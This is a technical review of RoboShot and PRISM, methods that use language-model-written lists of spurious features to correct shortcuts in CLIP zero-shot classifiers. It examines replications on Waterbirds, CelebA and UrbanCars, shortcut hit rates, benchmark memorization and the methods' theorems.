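This result doesn't carry over directly to RoboShot. Every prompt in WaffleCLIP still contains the class name, so averaging gives a steadier estimate of the class. RoboShot's directions don't contain the class name, and it gets no such benefit from noise. Suppose that u is a completely random direction of length one in d dimensions. Boosting along it adds (x·u)(u·c) to the score of a class with embedding c, and the expected value of this addition is

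$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot u)(u\cdot c)\big] = \frac{x\cdot c}{d}$$

With 512 dimensions, a random boost raises each class's score by about 0.2% of its value on average, so it doesn't change the order of the classes. Directions made from random words aren't completely random, because text embeddings occupy only part of the space, but they shouldn't systematically separate waterbirds from landbirds.

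The RoboShot paper doesn't include the natural control of replacing the helpful list with pairs of random phrases. On Waterbirds, lists from weaker language models gave much smaller gains, which shows that the two lists together matter but doesn't isolate the effect of the helpful one. Boosting alone gave a mean gain of 1.8 points and made results worse in seven of 17 cases, so the evidence that helpful descriptions contribute useful content is weak.

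A description can also improve accuracy for the wrong reason. *Black Sheep in the Herd* found that vision-language models rely too heavily on a few attributes that occur with a class but aren't part of it. If ChatGPT lists such an attribute as a true characteristic, boosting it makes the model rely on it even more.

### Tests by other researchers

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, ran RoboShot as a baseline for their own method, TIE. TIE also uses text to find the direction of a shortcut, but it moves all pictures with the same shortcut value by the same amount. If v_a is the length-one embedding of "a photo with a water background", TIE replaces the embedding x of each picture with a water background by

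$$x - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \text{the mean of } x\cdot v_a \text{ over those pictures}$$

TIE preserves the differences between pictures, whereas RoboShot sets that component to zero in every picture. TIE needs the background label of every test picture, but a variant called TIE* has CLIP guess these labels.

For CLIP ViT-B-32, CLIP ViT-L-14 and ALIGN on Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues report almost exactly the worst-group accuracies in the RoboShot paper, such as 54.41% and 45.17% for the two CLIP models. The figures for the same CLIP models on CelebA match too. Yet their uncorrected baselines are different, at 41.37% instead of 27.9% for ViT-B-32 on Waterbirds. The RoboShot figures may therefore come from the original set-up, so these rows add little independent evidence. The other five rows are new:

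| Dataset and model | Worst group, before → after RoboShot | Average, before → after RoboShot |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4% → 26.6% | 80.6% → 69.1% |
| CelebA, CLIP ResNet-50 | 69.7% → 74.0% | 81.6% → 80.9% |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2% → 53.3% | 70.2% → 59.8% |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8% → 32.8% | 61.8% → 53.1% |
| FMoW, CLIP ViT-L-14 | 18.1% → 10.9% | 26.0% → 19.8% |

ISIC contains pictures of benign and malignant skin lesions, and the shortcut is a coloured patch that appears next to some benign ones. In COVID-19, the task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the shortcut is the patient's gender. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of place, such as airports and crop fields, grouped by region of the world.

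Worst-group accuracy fell in three of the five new cases, with a mean loss of 2.5 points across all five, and average accuracy fell in every case. These runs come from researchers with a competing method, who had less reason to get the best results from RoboShot. It's also unclear which lists they used on the new datasets. Their main text describes generating shortcut prompts with tools such as ChatGPT, but according to their appendix, they gave every method they compared TIE's own prompts, which name the known shortcut. If the appendix is right, RoboShot failed on COVID-19 and FMoW even though the harmful list was correct.

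Lu and colleagues also varied the wording of the shortcut prompts on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-B-32. RoboShot's worst-group accuracy was 44.4% when the prompts only named the background and 46.0% when "A photo with a spurious feature" came before the name, both barely above the 41.4% without correction. TIE stayed near 70% with either wording, although it had the advantage of being given each picture's background.

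They explain this sensitivity with a simple model. A picture has a bird value and a background value, each of which is +1 or −1 plus random noise. The classifier gives the background a weight of 1 and the bird a weight of β. The harmful direction should contain only background, but it also contains some bird, with weight α. If the noise has variance one, β is greater than 1 and α is less than 1, the worst-group accuracies are

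$$\text{uncorrected: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta-1}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2}}\right), \qquad \text{after removal: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (These expressions follow from the model, but the paper's printed formula for RoboShot has a different denominator.) Removal therefore helps the worst group only if α is smaller than 1/β. With β = 2, the uncorrected classifier gets 67% of its worst group right. A perfect harmful direction raises this to 84%, a direction with α = 0.5 leaves it at 67%, and one with α = 0.8 lowers it to 56%.

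When the harmful direction is impure, removing it takes out some of the bird along with the background and leaves a score proportional to the bird value minus α times the background value. A water background then counts as evidence against a waterbird, so the worst group in this model is birds on their usual background. The better the original classifier is at recognising birds, the purer the harmful direction has to be for its removal to improve the classifier.

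## How often the language model names the right shortcut

If a harmful direction contains too much information about the bird, the language model may have named the wrong feature, or it may have named the right one in words that CLIP's text encoder handles badly. Accuracy figures don't show which happened. Finding out requires checking the list entries, and an entry can be right in one sense but wrong in another.

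### Three senses of "right"

Removing a feature named on the harmful list helps only if the classifier relies on that feature and the text direction made from the entry captures it in the embedding space. Both conditions are harder to check than whether the entry matches the dataset's known shortcut, the one its makers built in or labelled.

In CelebA, an entry can match the known shortcut, gender, even though the classifier doesn't rely on it much. Trained classifiers usually fail on blond men. But when Hosseini and colleagues asked the multimodal model Qwen2-VL whether the person in each picture had blond hair, it was right for 96.6% of the blond men and 98.3% of the blond women, which left almost no errors to fix for blond men. Its accuracy was lowest on women who weren't blond, at 74.8%, compared with 81.7% on men who weren't. Gender may therefore have some influence, though the hair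 labels are noisy and some of the answers counted as wrong may have been correct.

An entry can also count as a miss when it names a feature the classifier does use. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) searched for attributes linked to high error rates in classifiers that had learned shortcuts. On Waterbirds, it found the known mismatches between bird and background, but also "sky" for landbirds. Sky isn't one of the dataset's labelled backgrounds, so an entry naming it would count as a miss. Sky may only stand in for water, though, since pictures of open water usually show a lot of sky. Some of the other attributes were incomprehensible, and a person had to filter them out.

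An entry can also pass both of these checks and still give a poor direction. The words "land" and "water" name the known shortcut in Waterbirds, and CLIP relies on it, but removing the direction between them hardly helped the worst group. Removing a direction averaged from many related phrases did help.

Adila and colleagues give a formula for how good a direction has to be. Suppose that the embedding space contains k concepts at right angles to one another. The direction has weight γ on the shortcut and a random weight with variance σ² on each of the other concepts. If there is only one harmful direction, the share of the shortcut that remains after removal is, on average, at most

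$$\frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2}$$

The denominator is the expected squared length of the direction, and the numerator is the part of it unrelated to the shortcut. If γ is 1 and σ is 0.1, at most 2% of the shortcut remains with three concepts, but up to 50% can remain with 100, because small impurities add up. Adila and colleagues report that RoboShot tolerated noise of 10 to 20% of the signal in a simulation with only three concepts.

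The formula applies only after the language model has named a correct feature, so it doesn't help estimate how often the model does so.

### What a hit rate would take

The hit rate is the share of known shortcuts that a list contains. Neither the RoboShot paper nor *PRISM* reports one, and there is no published set of lists from which to calculate it. The harmful entries that the RoboShot paper prints for Waterbirds, "water background" and "land background", match the known shortcut, but they are examples meant to illustrate the method. *PRISM* gives the examples of desert for camels and bamboo for pandas, but neither animal is a class in its test datasets.

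Even complete lists would give only a very rough estimate of how often the language model names the right shortcut. Of the five image datasets in the RoboShot paper, only Waterbirds and CelebA have a known shortcut that a phrase can name, and *PRISM* uses the same two. With one shortcut and one list per dataset, the hit rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A useful estimate would need dozens of tasks with known shortcuts, and several lists for each because the model's answers vary.

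Measuring a hit rate would also require deciding what counts as a match, such as whether "pond" matches "water background". Hosseini and colleagues faced this problem when they compared GPT-4's candidates with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B. They embedded every candidate with a text model and, for each candidate from the other two models, found the most similar one on GPT-4's list. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, which "trees" and "pine trees" pass, between 42% and 52% of the other models' candidates had a match. With a threshold of 0.5, which also admits different but closely related objects, 62% to 69% did. The choice of matching rule could change a hit rate by a similar amount.

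A bad list can also have a high hit rate. A list of a hundred common backgrounds would almost certainly include the one in Waterbirds, but RoboShot uses every entry, so the other 99 also affect the classifier.

### Testing GPT-4's candidates on pictures

The nearest thing to a direct test is SpurLens, the method of Hosseini and colleagues. It doesn't compare GPT-4's candidates with a known answer. It measures whether a multimodal model relies on them:

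1. An object detector scores every picture of an object, such as a fire hydrant, for the presence of a candidate, such as a road.
2. The model under test sees the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
3. For each picture, it answers three differently worded questions about whether the object is there.
4. The gap is the share of correct answers on the high-scoring pictures minus the share on the low-scoring ones.

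The detector seems accurate enough for this. People agreed with it about nine times out of ten, and when they labelled the pictures themselves for 20 object-candidate pairs, the gaps from their labels correlated at 0.988 with the detector's.

Hosseini and colleagues keep only the candidate with the largest gap for each class. This inflates the result, because the largest of many gaps tends to be positive even if every candidate is useless. If chance alone produced gaps with a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest of 16 would average about 9. They therefore ranked the pictures at random 16 times, took the largest gap, and averaged this over 16 repetitions. The table gives the gap for GPT-4's best candidate before the slash and the random baseline after it, in percentage points:

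| Model under test | HardImageNet, 15 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes | COCO, 79 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 5.0 | 15.2 / 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 17.7 / 9.4 | 14.8 / 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 / 7.4 | 15.7 / 8.4 | 16.0 / 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 / 9.1 | 11.9 / 8.3 | 20.4 / 10.6 |

GPT-4's best candidate beat the baseline in all 12 cases, by 0.6 to 9.8 points. This is good evidence that its lists often contain something the tested model relies on, but the averages don't give the share of candidates that held up. The baseline may also be a little low. GPT-4 supplied 32 candidates per class, and if more than 16 survived the filters, a large gap was more likely to arise by chance than the baseline allows for.

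People had already picked shortcuts for HardImageNet's classes with the help of a neural network's features, so their choices can be compared with GPT-4's. Rankings based on the human choices gave gaps of 5.8, 12.1, 7.5 and 6.3 points for the four models, all smaller than the gaps for GPT-4's best candidates. But the comparison favors GPT-4, because it had many attempts per class and people had only one. For GPT-4o-mini, the human choice fell below the random baseline, which reflects the advantage of picking the maximum more than the quality of the human choice.

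SpurLens can also miss the strongest shortcut, because its filters discard candidates that nearly always accompany the object. One filtering prompt gives "train" and "railroad" as an example of an inseparable pair, yet a classifier might use a railway track to recognise a train. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for precision, not completeness.

Even a verified shortcut name may be of little use without a good way to act on it. Hosseini and colleagues told three of the models which cue had the largest gap for each class and warned them that the cue didn't prove whether the object was present. The average gap changed by less than two points, and it grew for two of the three models. They tested a warning in a prompt rather than removing the cue from an embedding, but this is another case where knowing the shortcut didn't fix the classifier.

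RoboShot prompts the language model for spurious differences, but other systems may prompt for the wrong kind of feature. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) look for groups of pictures on which a classifier does badly. They argue that earlier systems, including its predecessor HiBug, asked GPT simple questions and got attributes that mostly describe the main object, such as its colour or type. Such a list would leave out the background, which is the shortcut in Waterbirds, however much the language model knew about birds.

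### Accuracy with lists from different language models

Without hit rates, the remaining evidence is how accuracy changes when a different language model writes the lists. Adila and colleagues did this for CLIP ViT-B-32. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with the uncorrected classifier, in percentage points:

| Source of the lists | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
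| ChatGPT | +26.5 | +7.8 | +4.2 | +12.5 |
| GPT-2 | +12.0 | +1.4 | −8.1 | +5.6 |
| LLaMA | +8.6 | +9.3 | −10.2 | −2.3 |
| Flan-T5 | +4.5 | −4.5 | −1.8 | 0.0 |

With lists from GPT-2, LLaMA or Flan-T5, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy in six of 12 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. The paper says that RoboShot still outperforms the uncorrected classifier with weaker language models, but these results don't support that as a general claim.

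All three weaker models helped on Waterbirds and did harm on PACS. Their mean change was +5.2 points on the two datasets with a nameable shortcut and −2.8 points on PACS and VLCS. The reason may be that even a weak language model can name an obvious shortcut but produces irrelevant entries when there isn't one. The number of classes could also explain the pattern, because irrelevant entries do more damage when RoboShot pairs them across five or seven classes.

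Newer language models didn't always give better results. GPT-2 did better than the newer Flan-T5 on three of the four datasets, and the prompts can't explain the difference because both models completed the same sentence stems. Flan-T5's lists also lowered average accuracy on all four datasets, including a drop of 8.6 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA, LLaMA did slightly better than ChatGPT.

Adila and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' answers are still precise about which features are useful. The five losses make this doubtful, but accuracy can't settle the question because it also depends on how CLIP embeds the phrases. *PRISM*'s comparison of language models on CelebA has the same problem, and model size did not predict the results well there. The worst result came from a model with 70 billion parameters and the second best from one with about 8 billion, according to the paper's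 parameter counts, which can only be estimates for OpenAI's models.

None of these language models is current. Newer ones can probably identify more of the things that occur together in the world, but that helps them name only some kinds of shortcut.

### Which shortcuts a language model can guess

A language model should do well when the shortcut is a natural association that people write about, such as camels and deserts, and that association distinguishes the classes in the task. Hosseini and colleagues print three language models' candidates for "howler monkey", and all three include water, rain, fruit and vines. These describe a rainforest and would fit any other animal that lives there nearly as well. The forest is an excellent shortcut for telling howler monkeys from camels, but it's useless for telling them from sloths, and Qwen2.5 lists "sloth" among the things that appear with howler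 monkeys. RoboShot has an advantage here because it prompts ChatGPT for differences between the classes.

Artefacts of data collection, such as the coloured patches in ISIC, are much harder to guess from class names, but a language model that accepts pictures as input has a better chance of naming them. Chen and colleagues give GPT pairs of pictures from the dataset and ask for attributes that differ between them. They also ask separately about the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, including its lighting and resolution. Properties of the whole picture are easy to overlook when the model is given only a class name.

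This limitation matters less for zero-shot classifiers than for classifiers trained on the dataset. If the makers of Waterbirds had pasted waterbirds onto brick walls and landbirds onto wooden fences, a network trained on those pictures would learn the backgrounds as a shortcut, and no language model would name that shortcut from the class names alone. But CLIP learned its shortcuts from the web, not from the dataset, so it would have no basis for connecting waterbirds with bricks.

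A language model's task is harder when the shortcuts belong to a specialised model. BiomedCLIP, for example, was trained on biomedical data, and the habits of the people who produced the images may have introduced associations that general text rarely mentions.

### Whether ChatGPT remembers Waterbirds

Success on Waterbirds could also come from memorization. Waterbirds had been a standard benchmark for years when Adila and colleagues queried ChatGPT, and their question contained "spurious", "waterbirds" and "landbirds", words that rarely occur together except in papers about this dataset. A language model trained on such papers could recall the answer "water background" without inferring it, and that success wouldn't carry over to a new task. Neither Adila and colleagues nor *PRISM* tests for this.

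OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, and Sagawa and colleagues published Waterbirds that November, so GPT-2 can't have been trained on text about the benchmark. Its lists still raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points. Lists from LLaMA, which came out in 2023 and could have been trained on such text, raised it by only 8.6. Some improvement is therefore possible without memory of the benchmark. Memory could still account for part of ChatGPT's 26.5-point gain, although a better model and better prompts could explain the larger gain just as well.

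GPT-2's gain doesn't show much knowledge about photographs either, because the class names already contain the words "water" and "land".

SpurLens gives some evidence that GPT-4 is not mainly repeating published answers. GPT-4 may have read about the shortcuts in HardImageNet, whose classes were selected for their strong shortcuts, and in the 100 ImageNet classes, which come from an earlier study of shortcuts. COCO is a general collection of everyday scenes, and its shortcuts are less famous, so GPT-4's candidates should have done worst there if it were mainly repeating what it had read. For three of the four models, the candidates' lead over the random baseline was at least as large on COCO as on the other two datasets, and for Llama-3.2 it was only slightly smaller than on HardImageNet.

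An easy, direct test would be to replace "waterbirds" and "landbirds" with lists of species, leave out the word "spurious", and see whether water and land still appear in the answers. Hosseini and colleagues already define "waterbird" by a list that runs from albatross to Pacific loon when they question multimodal models about the pictures. A dataset built after the language model's training would be a stronger test.

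### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Pneumothorax, the condition in the CXR14 task, is a medical example of how a shortcut can be "right" in one of the three senses but not another. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so X-rays of treated patients can show both the condition and the tube. A classifier that relies on the tube would do well on these patients and badly on untreated ones.

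A language model could plausibly name chest drains as a shortcut for pneumothorax, because medical texts often mention the two together. But it might put the drain on the helpful list instead of the harmful one. RoboShot builds the helpful list by prompting the model for true visual differences, and a chest drain is a real, visible difference between many of the pictures. Boosting that feature would strengthen the shortcut.

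Even if the drain appears on the harmful list, the classifier may not rely on it. BiomedCLIP's low accuracy on CXR14 could have other causes, such as a general bias toward one class. Testing this would require comparing its accuracy on pneumothorax X-rays with and without a visible drain.

Finding a text direction for the shortcut is also difficult. RoboShot needs two values of one feature, and the natural opposite of "chest drain" is "no chest drain". The difference between those two embeddings may reflect the word "no" more than the drain. If BiomedCLIP learned from texts that mention the drain and the condition together, the direction may also contain some of the condition, so removing that direction would remove some of the information the classifier needs.

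RoboShot's gain on CXR14 doesn't settle any of this, because the test's only groups were the two classes. A useful test would split the pneumothorax X-rays by whether a drain is visible and report results separately for untreated patients, who most need the condition to be noticed.

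## What a wrong list does to the classifier

ChatGPT could make other mistakes besides putting chest drains on the helpful list. It could leave them off both lists, and the shortcut would stay as strong as before. Or it could put the visible signs of a collapsed lung on the harmful list, and RoboShot would remove what the classifier needs most. Some of these mistakes do more damage than others, and we can compare them using the toy example of the landbird over water.

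### Wrong lists in the toy example

The picture's embedding in that example is 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, and its untouched score for waterbird is 0.1. The score for landbird is always the negative of this, so a positive score means that the classifier gives the wrong answer. A good harmful list contains the water direction, 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. A good helpful list contains the core direction, 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird. The table applies RoboShot's formulas to several wrong lists, again without the division by length:

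| What RoboShot does | Water | Landbird | Score for waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Removes or boosts an unrelated direction | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Removes the core direction | 0.659 | −0.073 | 0.307 |
| Boosts the water direction | 1.424 | 0.380 | 0.341 |
| Removes the core direction and boosts the water direction | 1.301 | −0.002 | 0.521 |
| Misses the shortcut but boosts the core direction | 0.741 | 0.673 | −0.107 |
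| Uses both lists correctly | −0.001 | 0.434 | −0.260 |

An unrelated direction, perhaps one for the time of day, is at right angles to both water and landbird, so it doesn't affect the score. But few real phrases are that unrelated to everything else, and a long list of irrelevant entries does harm. If RoboShot removed 100 random, mutually perpendicular directions from a 512-dimensional embedding, it would delete about a fifth of the embedding's squared length on average, including some of its information about the bird.

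Removing the core direction leaves the picture's embedding nearly all water, with even a trace of waterbird. Boosting the water direction gives the wrong class a slightly higher score than removal does, but only because boosting makes the embedding longer. The picture's cosine similarity with the waterbird prompt, which ignores length, rises from 0.18 to 0.32 after boosting water and to 0.64 after removing the core direction. Removal is the worse mistake here, and boosting the core direction later can't undo it because doubling a component of zero still gives zero.

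An entry on both lists has the same effect as one on the harmful list alone. Putting the water direction on both lists is therefore harmless, but putting the core direction on both gives a score of 0.307.

Leaving the shortcut off the harmful list is the mildest of these mistakes if the helpful list is good. Without boosting, the classifier needs a landbird component two-thirds as large as the water component to get a picture of a landbird on water right. Boosting a pure landbird direction lowers this to one-third. Real helpful lists seem to offer less protection, since boosting alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 2.6 points on average.

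A wrong list is also hard to notice from ordinary pictures. A landbird over land has a score of −0.46 for waterbird. The score is −0.34 after RoboShot removes the core direction and −0.68 after it boosts the water direction. The classifier is right in both cases, and the second mistake makes its answer look more certain. Average accuracy can therefore stay high, or rise, while the classifier gets worse at unusual pictures. *PRISM* reports such a result on CelebA with Llama 3.2's descriptions.

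Many entries will be partly right. Suppose the harmful direction is water + b landbird. Removing it corrects the example only if b is below 3/7, the ratio of landbird to water in the picture. At exactly 3/7, the direction is parallel to the picture's embedding, so removing it leaves nothing. Between 3/7 and 2/3, the answer is still wrong but the score is lower than it was without the correction. Above 2/3, the score is higher.

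A text direction for water is more likely to contain some waterbird than some landbird, because texts mention waterbirds and water together. This changes which pictures removal harms. Removal still corrects a landbird over water unless the direction contains at least 1.5 times as much waterbird as water. But once the direction contains more than 3/7 as much waterbird as water, removal makes the classifier get a waterbird over water wrong, which it got right before. Waterbirds over water can then become the worst group.

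*PRISM* uses no helpful list, so it can't boost a shortcut by mistake, but it also can't correct for a shortcut that the harmful list misses. If the list contains weather instead of background, the projection learns to ignore weather, and the background still influences the classifier. If the list contains beak length, the loss pulls "a waterbird with a long beak" and "a waterbird with a short beak" together, and the projection learns to ignore beaks. The class names in the descriptions give some protection, because the loss also keeps waterbirds and landbirds apart.

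### What the theorems cover

Adila and colleagues prove two theorems about how much error in the directions RoboShot can tolerate. They model the embedding space as k perpendicular concepts, of which S are harmful, R are helpful and the rest are neutral. The picture has weight α_s on harmful concept s before the correction and A_s afterwards. Each text direction t has a fixed weight γ_t on the concept it targets and a random weight, with mean zero and variance σ², on every other concept. (The paper allows a separate variance for neutral concepts, but the bounds use a single σ.)

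Theorem 4.1 limits how much of a harmful concept remains on average:

$$|\mathbb{E}A_s| \;\le\; \left|\frac{(k-1)\,\alpha_s\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2}\right| + \left|\sum_{t\neq s}\frac{\alpha_s\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\right|$$

The sum runs over all the other text directions, harmful and helpful. The bound shrinks as the direction has more weight on its target and less noise, and it is zero when there is no noise.

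With 100 concepts, noise of 0.1 and a signal of 1, the first term is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 times the original weight. Each further direction adds 0.01. With one harmful and one helpful direction, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the harmful weight will on average be no larger than at the start.

The paper's Corollary C.1.1 is more useful. It covers removal without boosting, so the sum includes only the other harmful directions. Its main term is the limit already given for a single harmful direction, α_s(k − 1)σ² / (γ_s² + (k − 1)σ²). This term never exceeds the original weight, and for the same numbers it is about half that weight.

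Theorem 4.2 is about the weight A_r of a helpful concept after the full correction:

$$\mathbb{E}A_r \;\ge\; \left(1+\frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2+(k-1)\,\sigma^2}\right)\alpha_r$$

A perfect direction doubles the helpful weight. The table shows how quickly the guarantees weaken with noise when there are 100 concepts and the signal is 1:

| Noise σ | Harmful weight left, main term of Theorem 4.1 | Harmful weight left, main term of Corollary C.1.1 | Helpful weight multiplied by at least (Theorem 4.2) |
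|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.96 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Theorem 4.2 also assumes that all the picture's harmful weights are zero or negative. If water and land are opposite directions, this can't be true for both pictures over water and pictures over land. The printed proof uses the assumption to drop a term, but that term seems to contain the wrong weight. It should contain the helpful weight, so removal slightly reduces the helpful concept too. Another theorem in the same appendix shows that this loss is at most 1% per harmful direction when the noise is 0.1.

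A larger limitation is that these results are averages over many random directions. In the proofs, the terms that mix different concepts cancel because they are as likely to be positive as negative. A user has only one list, and its errors may not cancel.

The most important assumption is that each harmful direction has its fixed weight on a truly harmful concept, and each helpful direction on a truly helpful one. The theorems therefore cover imprecise lists but not mistaken ones, such as a harmful list that contains the helpful feature "long beak".

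The same algebra can still describe that case. If a direction on the harmful list targets a core feature, the corollary's main term limits how much of that feature survives removal: at most half with noise of 0.1, at most a fifth with noise of 0.05, and nothing with a perfect direction. A less noisy direction removes more of its target, even when the target was listed by mistake. For example, averaging the embeddings of many related phrases greatly improved the direction between land and water, but it would also help RoboShot remove more of the beak feature if beaks were on the harmful list.

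### A simulation with noisy directions

Adila and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. They used three perpendicular concepts, one helpful, one harmful and one neutral, and generated 10,000 points in four equal groups. The helpful and harmful concepts had equal weight in both the points and the class prompts. In the two groups where these concepts disagreed, they cancelled out on average, so the uncorrected classifier could do no better than chance.

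The researchers then gave RoboShot one harmful and one helpful direction, each with a weight of 1 on its target concept and a random weight on the other. They repeated the experiment 100 times at different noise levels. RoboShot restored worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy with noise up to about 10 to 20% of the signal.

We would expect this tolerance from the toy example. With 20% noise, the harmful direction typically contains about a fifth as much of the helpful concept as of the harmful one. Both concepts are equally strong in the simulated points, so removal fails for a typical point only when the direction contains as much of the helpful concept as of the harmful one.

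The result doesn't carry over to spaces with many concepts. In the simulation, the noise on the neutral concept was only 1%, so each direction could be wrong in only one important way. With 100 concepts, if a direction had a 10% impurity from each unintended concept, the impurities together would be about as strong as the signal.

The simulation also shares the theorems' main assumption. It never puts the helpful concept on the harmful list or leaves the harmful concept out.

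### An expert list on UrbanCars

Comparisons of language models show that some lists lower worst-group accuracy, but not what was wrong with those lists. Mertia and colleagues come closer to showing this in their preprint, because they also test *PRISM* with an expert list, written with knowledge of the dataset's real shortcuts. They propose a rival method that uses no list, so they are evaluating RoboShot and *PRISM* as competitors, though they report that they tuned every setting of every method.

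The main test is UrbanCars, where the classes are urban cars and country cars. One shortcut is the background, and the other is an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant in the city or a cow in the country. Worst joint accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups in which both shortcuts point to the wrong class.

Mertia and colleagues classify the corrected embeddings in two ways. One is the usual zero-shot rule, which compares each picture with the class prompts. The other is a trained linear head, a simple classifier that learns from labelled pictures how much weight to give each dimension of the embedding. All the results are for CLIP ViT-L/14:

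| Correction | Zero-shot, worst joint | Zero-shot, overall | Trained head, worst joint | Trained head, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 50.00% | 38.71% | 81.18% |
| RoboShot | 0.00% | 51.81% | 8.06% | 72.40% |
| PRISM-mini, language model's list | 6.45% | 53.63% | 11.29% | 73.79% |
| PRISM-mini, expert list | 9.68% | 55.65% | 20.97% | 76.61% |
| PRISM, language model's list | 1.61% | 53.43% | 3.23% | 61.49% |
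| PRISM, expert list | 30.65% | 59.48% | 17.74% | 67.94% |

Every correction lowered the trained head's worst joint accuracy. It fell from 38.71% on uncorrected embeddings to 8.06% with RoboShot and 3.23% with *PRISM*. The expert list raised *PRISM*'s result to 17.74%, still less than half of the accuracy without correction.

Under the zero-shot rule, none of the corrections did harm. *PRISM* raised worst joint accuracy from 0% to 1.61%, and to 30.65% with the expert list. So, at least on this dataset, the preprint's central finding that these methods can be worse than doing nothing depends on the trained head.

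A wrong list could do little harm to these zero-shot results, though, because uncorrected CLIP was already at 0% on the worst group and at chance level overall. All the worst joint accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the group has only 62 pictures, and that *PRISM* got one of them right with the language model's list and 19 with the expert list. The result with the expert list is a clear improvement but still worse than guessing.

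### Why a trained head gives a different verdict

Suppose that a correction multiplies each embedding x by a matrix P, and that the head learns the weights w. Then

$$w\cdot(Px) = (P^\top w)\cdot x$$

Every linear classifier that the head could learn from the corrected embeddings was therefore also available on the original ones. (RoboShot also rescales each picture's embedding, but this doesn't change its direction.) A correction can't give the head new information, so it can help only by making the shortcut harder to use. It does harm if it makes core features harder to use.

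A zero-shot classifier can't adapt to the correction because its class prompts are fixed, but a trained head can. If some of the shortcut is left in the embedding and predicts the right class for most of the training pictures, the head will learn to use it again. If the correction has also weakened the core features, the head may rely on the shortcut more than before.

The test with a trained head is therefore informative about what remains in the embedding, but RoboShot and *PRISM* were made to avoid the need for labeled pictures. Someone with enough labels to train a head on UrbanCars would do better to leave these corrections out.

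### What the expert list does and doesn't fix

The expert list improved worst joint accuracy for *PRISM* and PRISM-mini under both rules, so the language model's list was part of the problem. Mertia and colleagues suggest that a language model can guess the background but not the object, because the makers of UrbanCars pasted the objects into the pictures and the pairing doesn't reflect a common pattern in the world. This explanation is hard to accept for the objects in their own prompts, since cows are common in the countryside, and fire hydrants and traffic cones are common in cities. They don't print the language model's lists, so readers can't check whether the object was missing.

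In the expert test, PRISM-mini received only the values of the two shortcuts, and its zero-shot worst joint accuracy rose by 3.2 points. PRISM received complete sentences for all eight combinations of class, background and object, and gained 29 points. Some of that larger gain may come from better sentences rather than from the changed shortcut names.

Even those sentences may teach *PRISM* the wrong feature. In the eight examples printed in the preprint, three of the urban cars are "sleek" and the fourth is "glossy", but neither word describes any of the country cars. *PRISM* learns to keep whatever separates the descriptions of the two classes, so it would treat shininess as a core feature if the other sentences follow this pattern.

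The class names cause a more basic problem, which even a perfect list of shortcuts can't solve. The expert prompts call the classes "urban car" and "country car", and the background is also either urban or country. The direction between the classes in CLIP's text space is therefore probably close to the direction between the backgrounds. If so, a projection learned from text may be unable to remove the background without removing most of the difference between the class names. Class prompts that described the cars themselves might solve this problem.

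Mertia and colleagues have another explanation for the remaining failure. Leaving out the class component that the prompts share, they found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the text directions of the two shortcuts. They argue that because the directions overlap, removing one leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier then relies on that part instead. Earlier work on UrbanCars described the same kind of problem for trained classifiers, where fixing one shortcut made another worse.

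The geometry doesn't support the role they give to the overlap. Removing one direction leaves the other with √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.81 of its original length, whereas it would keep its full length if the two were perpendicular. So when a list contains only one of the two shortcuts, the overlap slightly reduces the effect of the omission, because removing one shortcut also removes part of the other. When the list contains both, PRISM-mini's projection removes everything the phrases span, whatever the angle between them.

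A classifier can still shift its reliance from one shortcut to another, but it could do so even without any overlap. The remaining failure more likely comes from the text directions. They may miss much of what distinguishes a picture of a street from a picture of a field, or they may contain information about the cars. The preprint mentions the second possibility. In its measurements, pictures of the same class with the same background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630, which fell to 0.589 when only the background changed and to 0.584 when only the class changed. CLIP thus represents the background about as strongly as the car, so even a small error in a text direction could remove as much of one as of the other.

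### BAR, BFFHQ and Waterbirds

The preprint also covers three datasets with a single shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy under the zero-shot rule, with overall accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | No correction | RoboShot | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 74.65% (96.49%) | 0.00% (24.08%) | 74.65% (96.49%) | 76.06% (95.96%) |
| BFFHQ | 37.60% (70.70%) | 2.80% (47.90%) | 39.20% (73.60%) | 87.60% (91.80%) |
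| Waterbirds | 39.60% (86.20%) | 41.90% (72.10%) | 53.43% (87.23%) | 67.91% (89.18%) |

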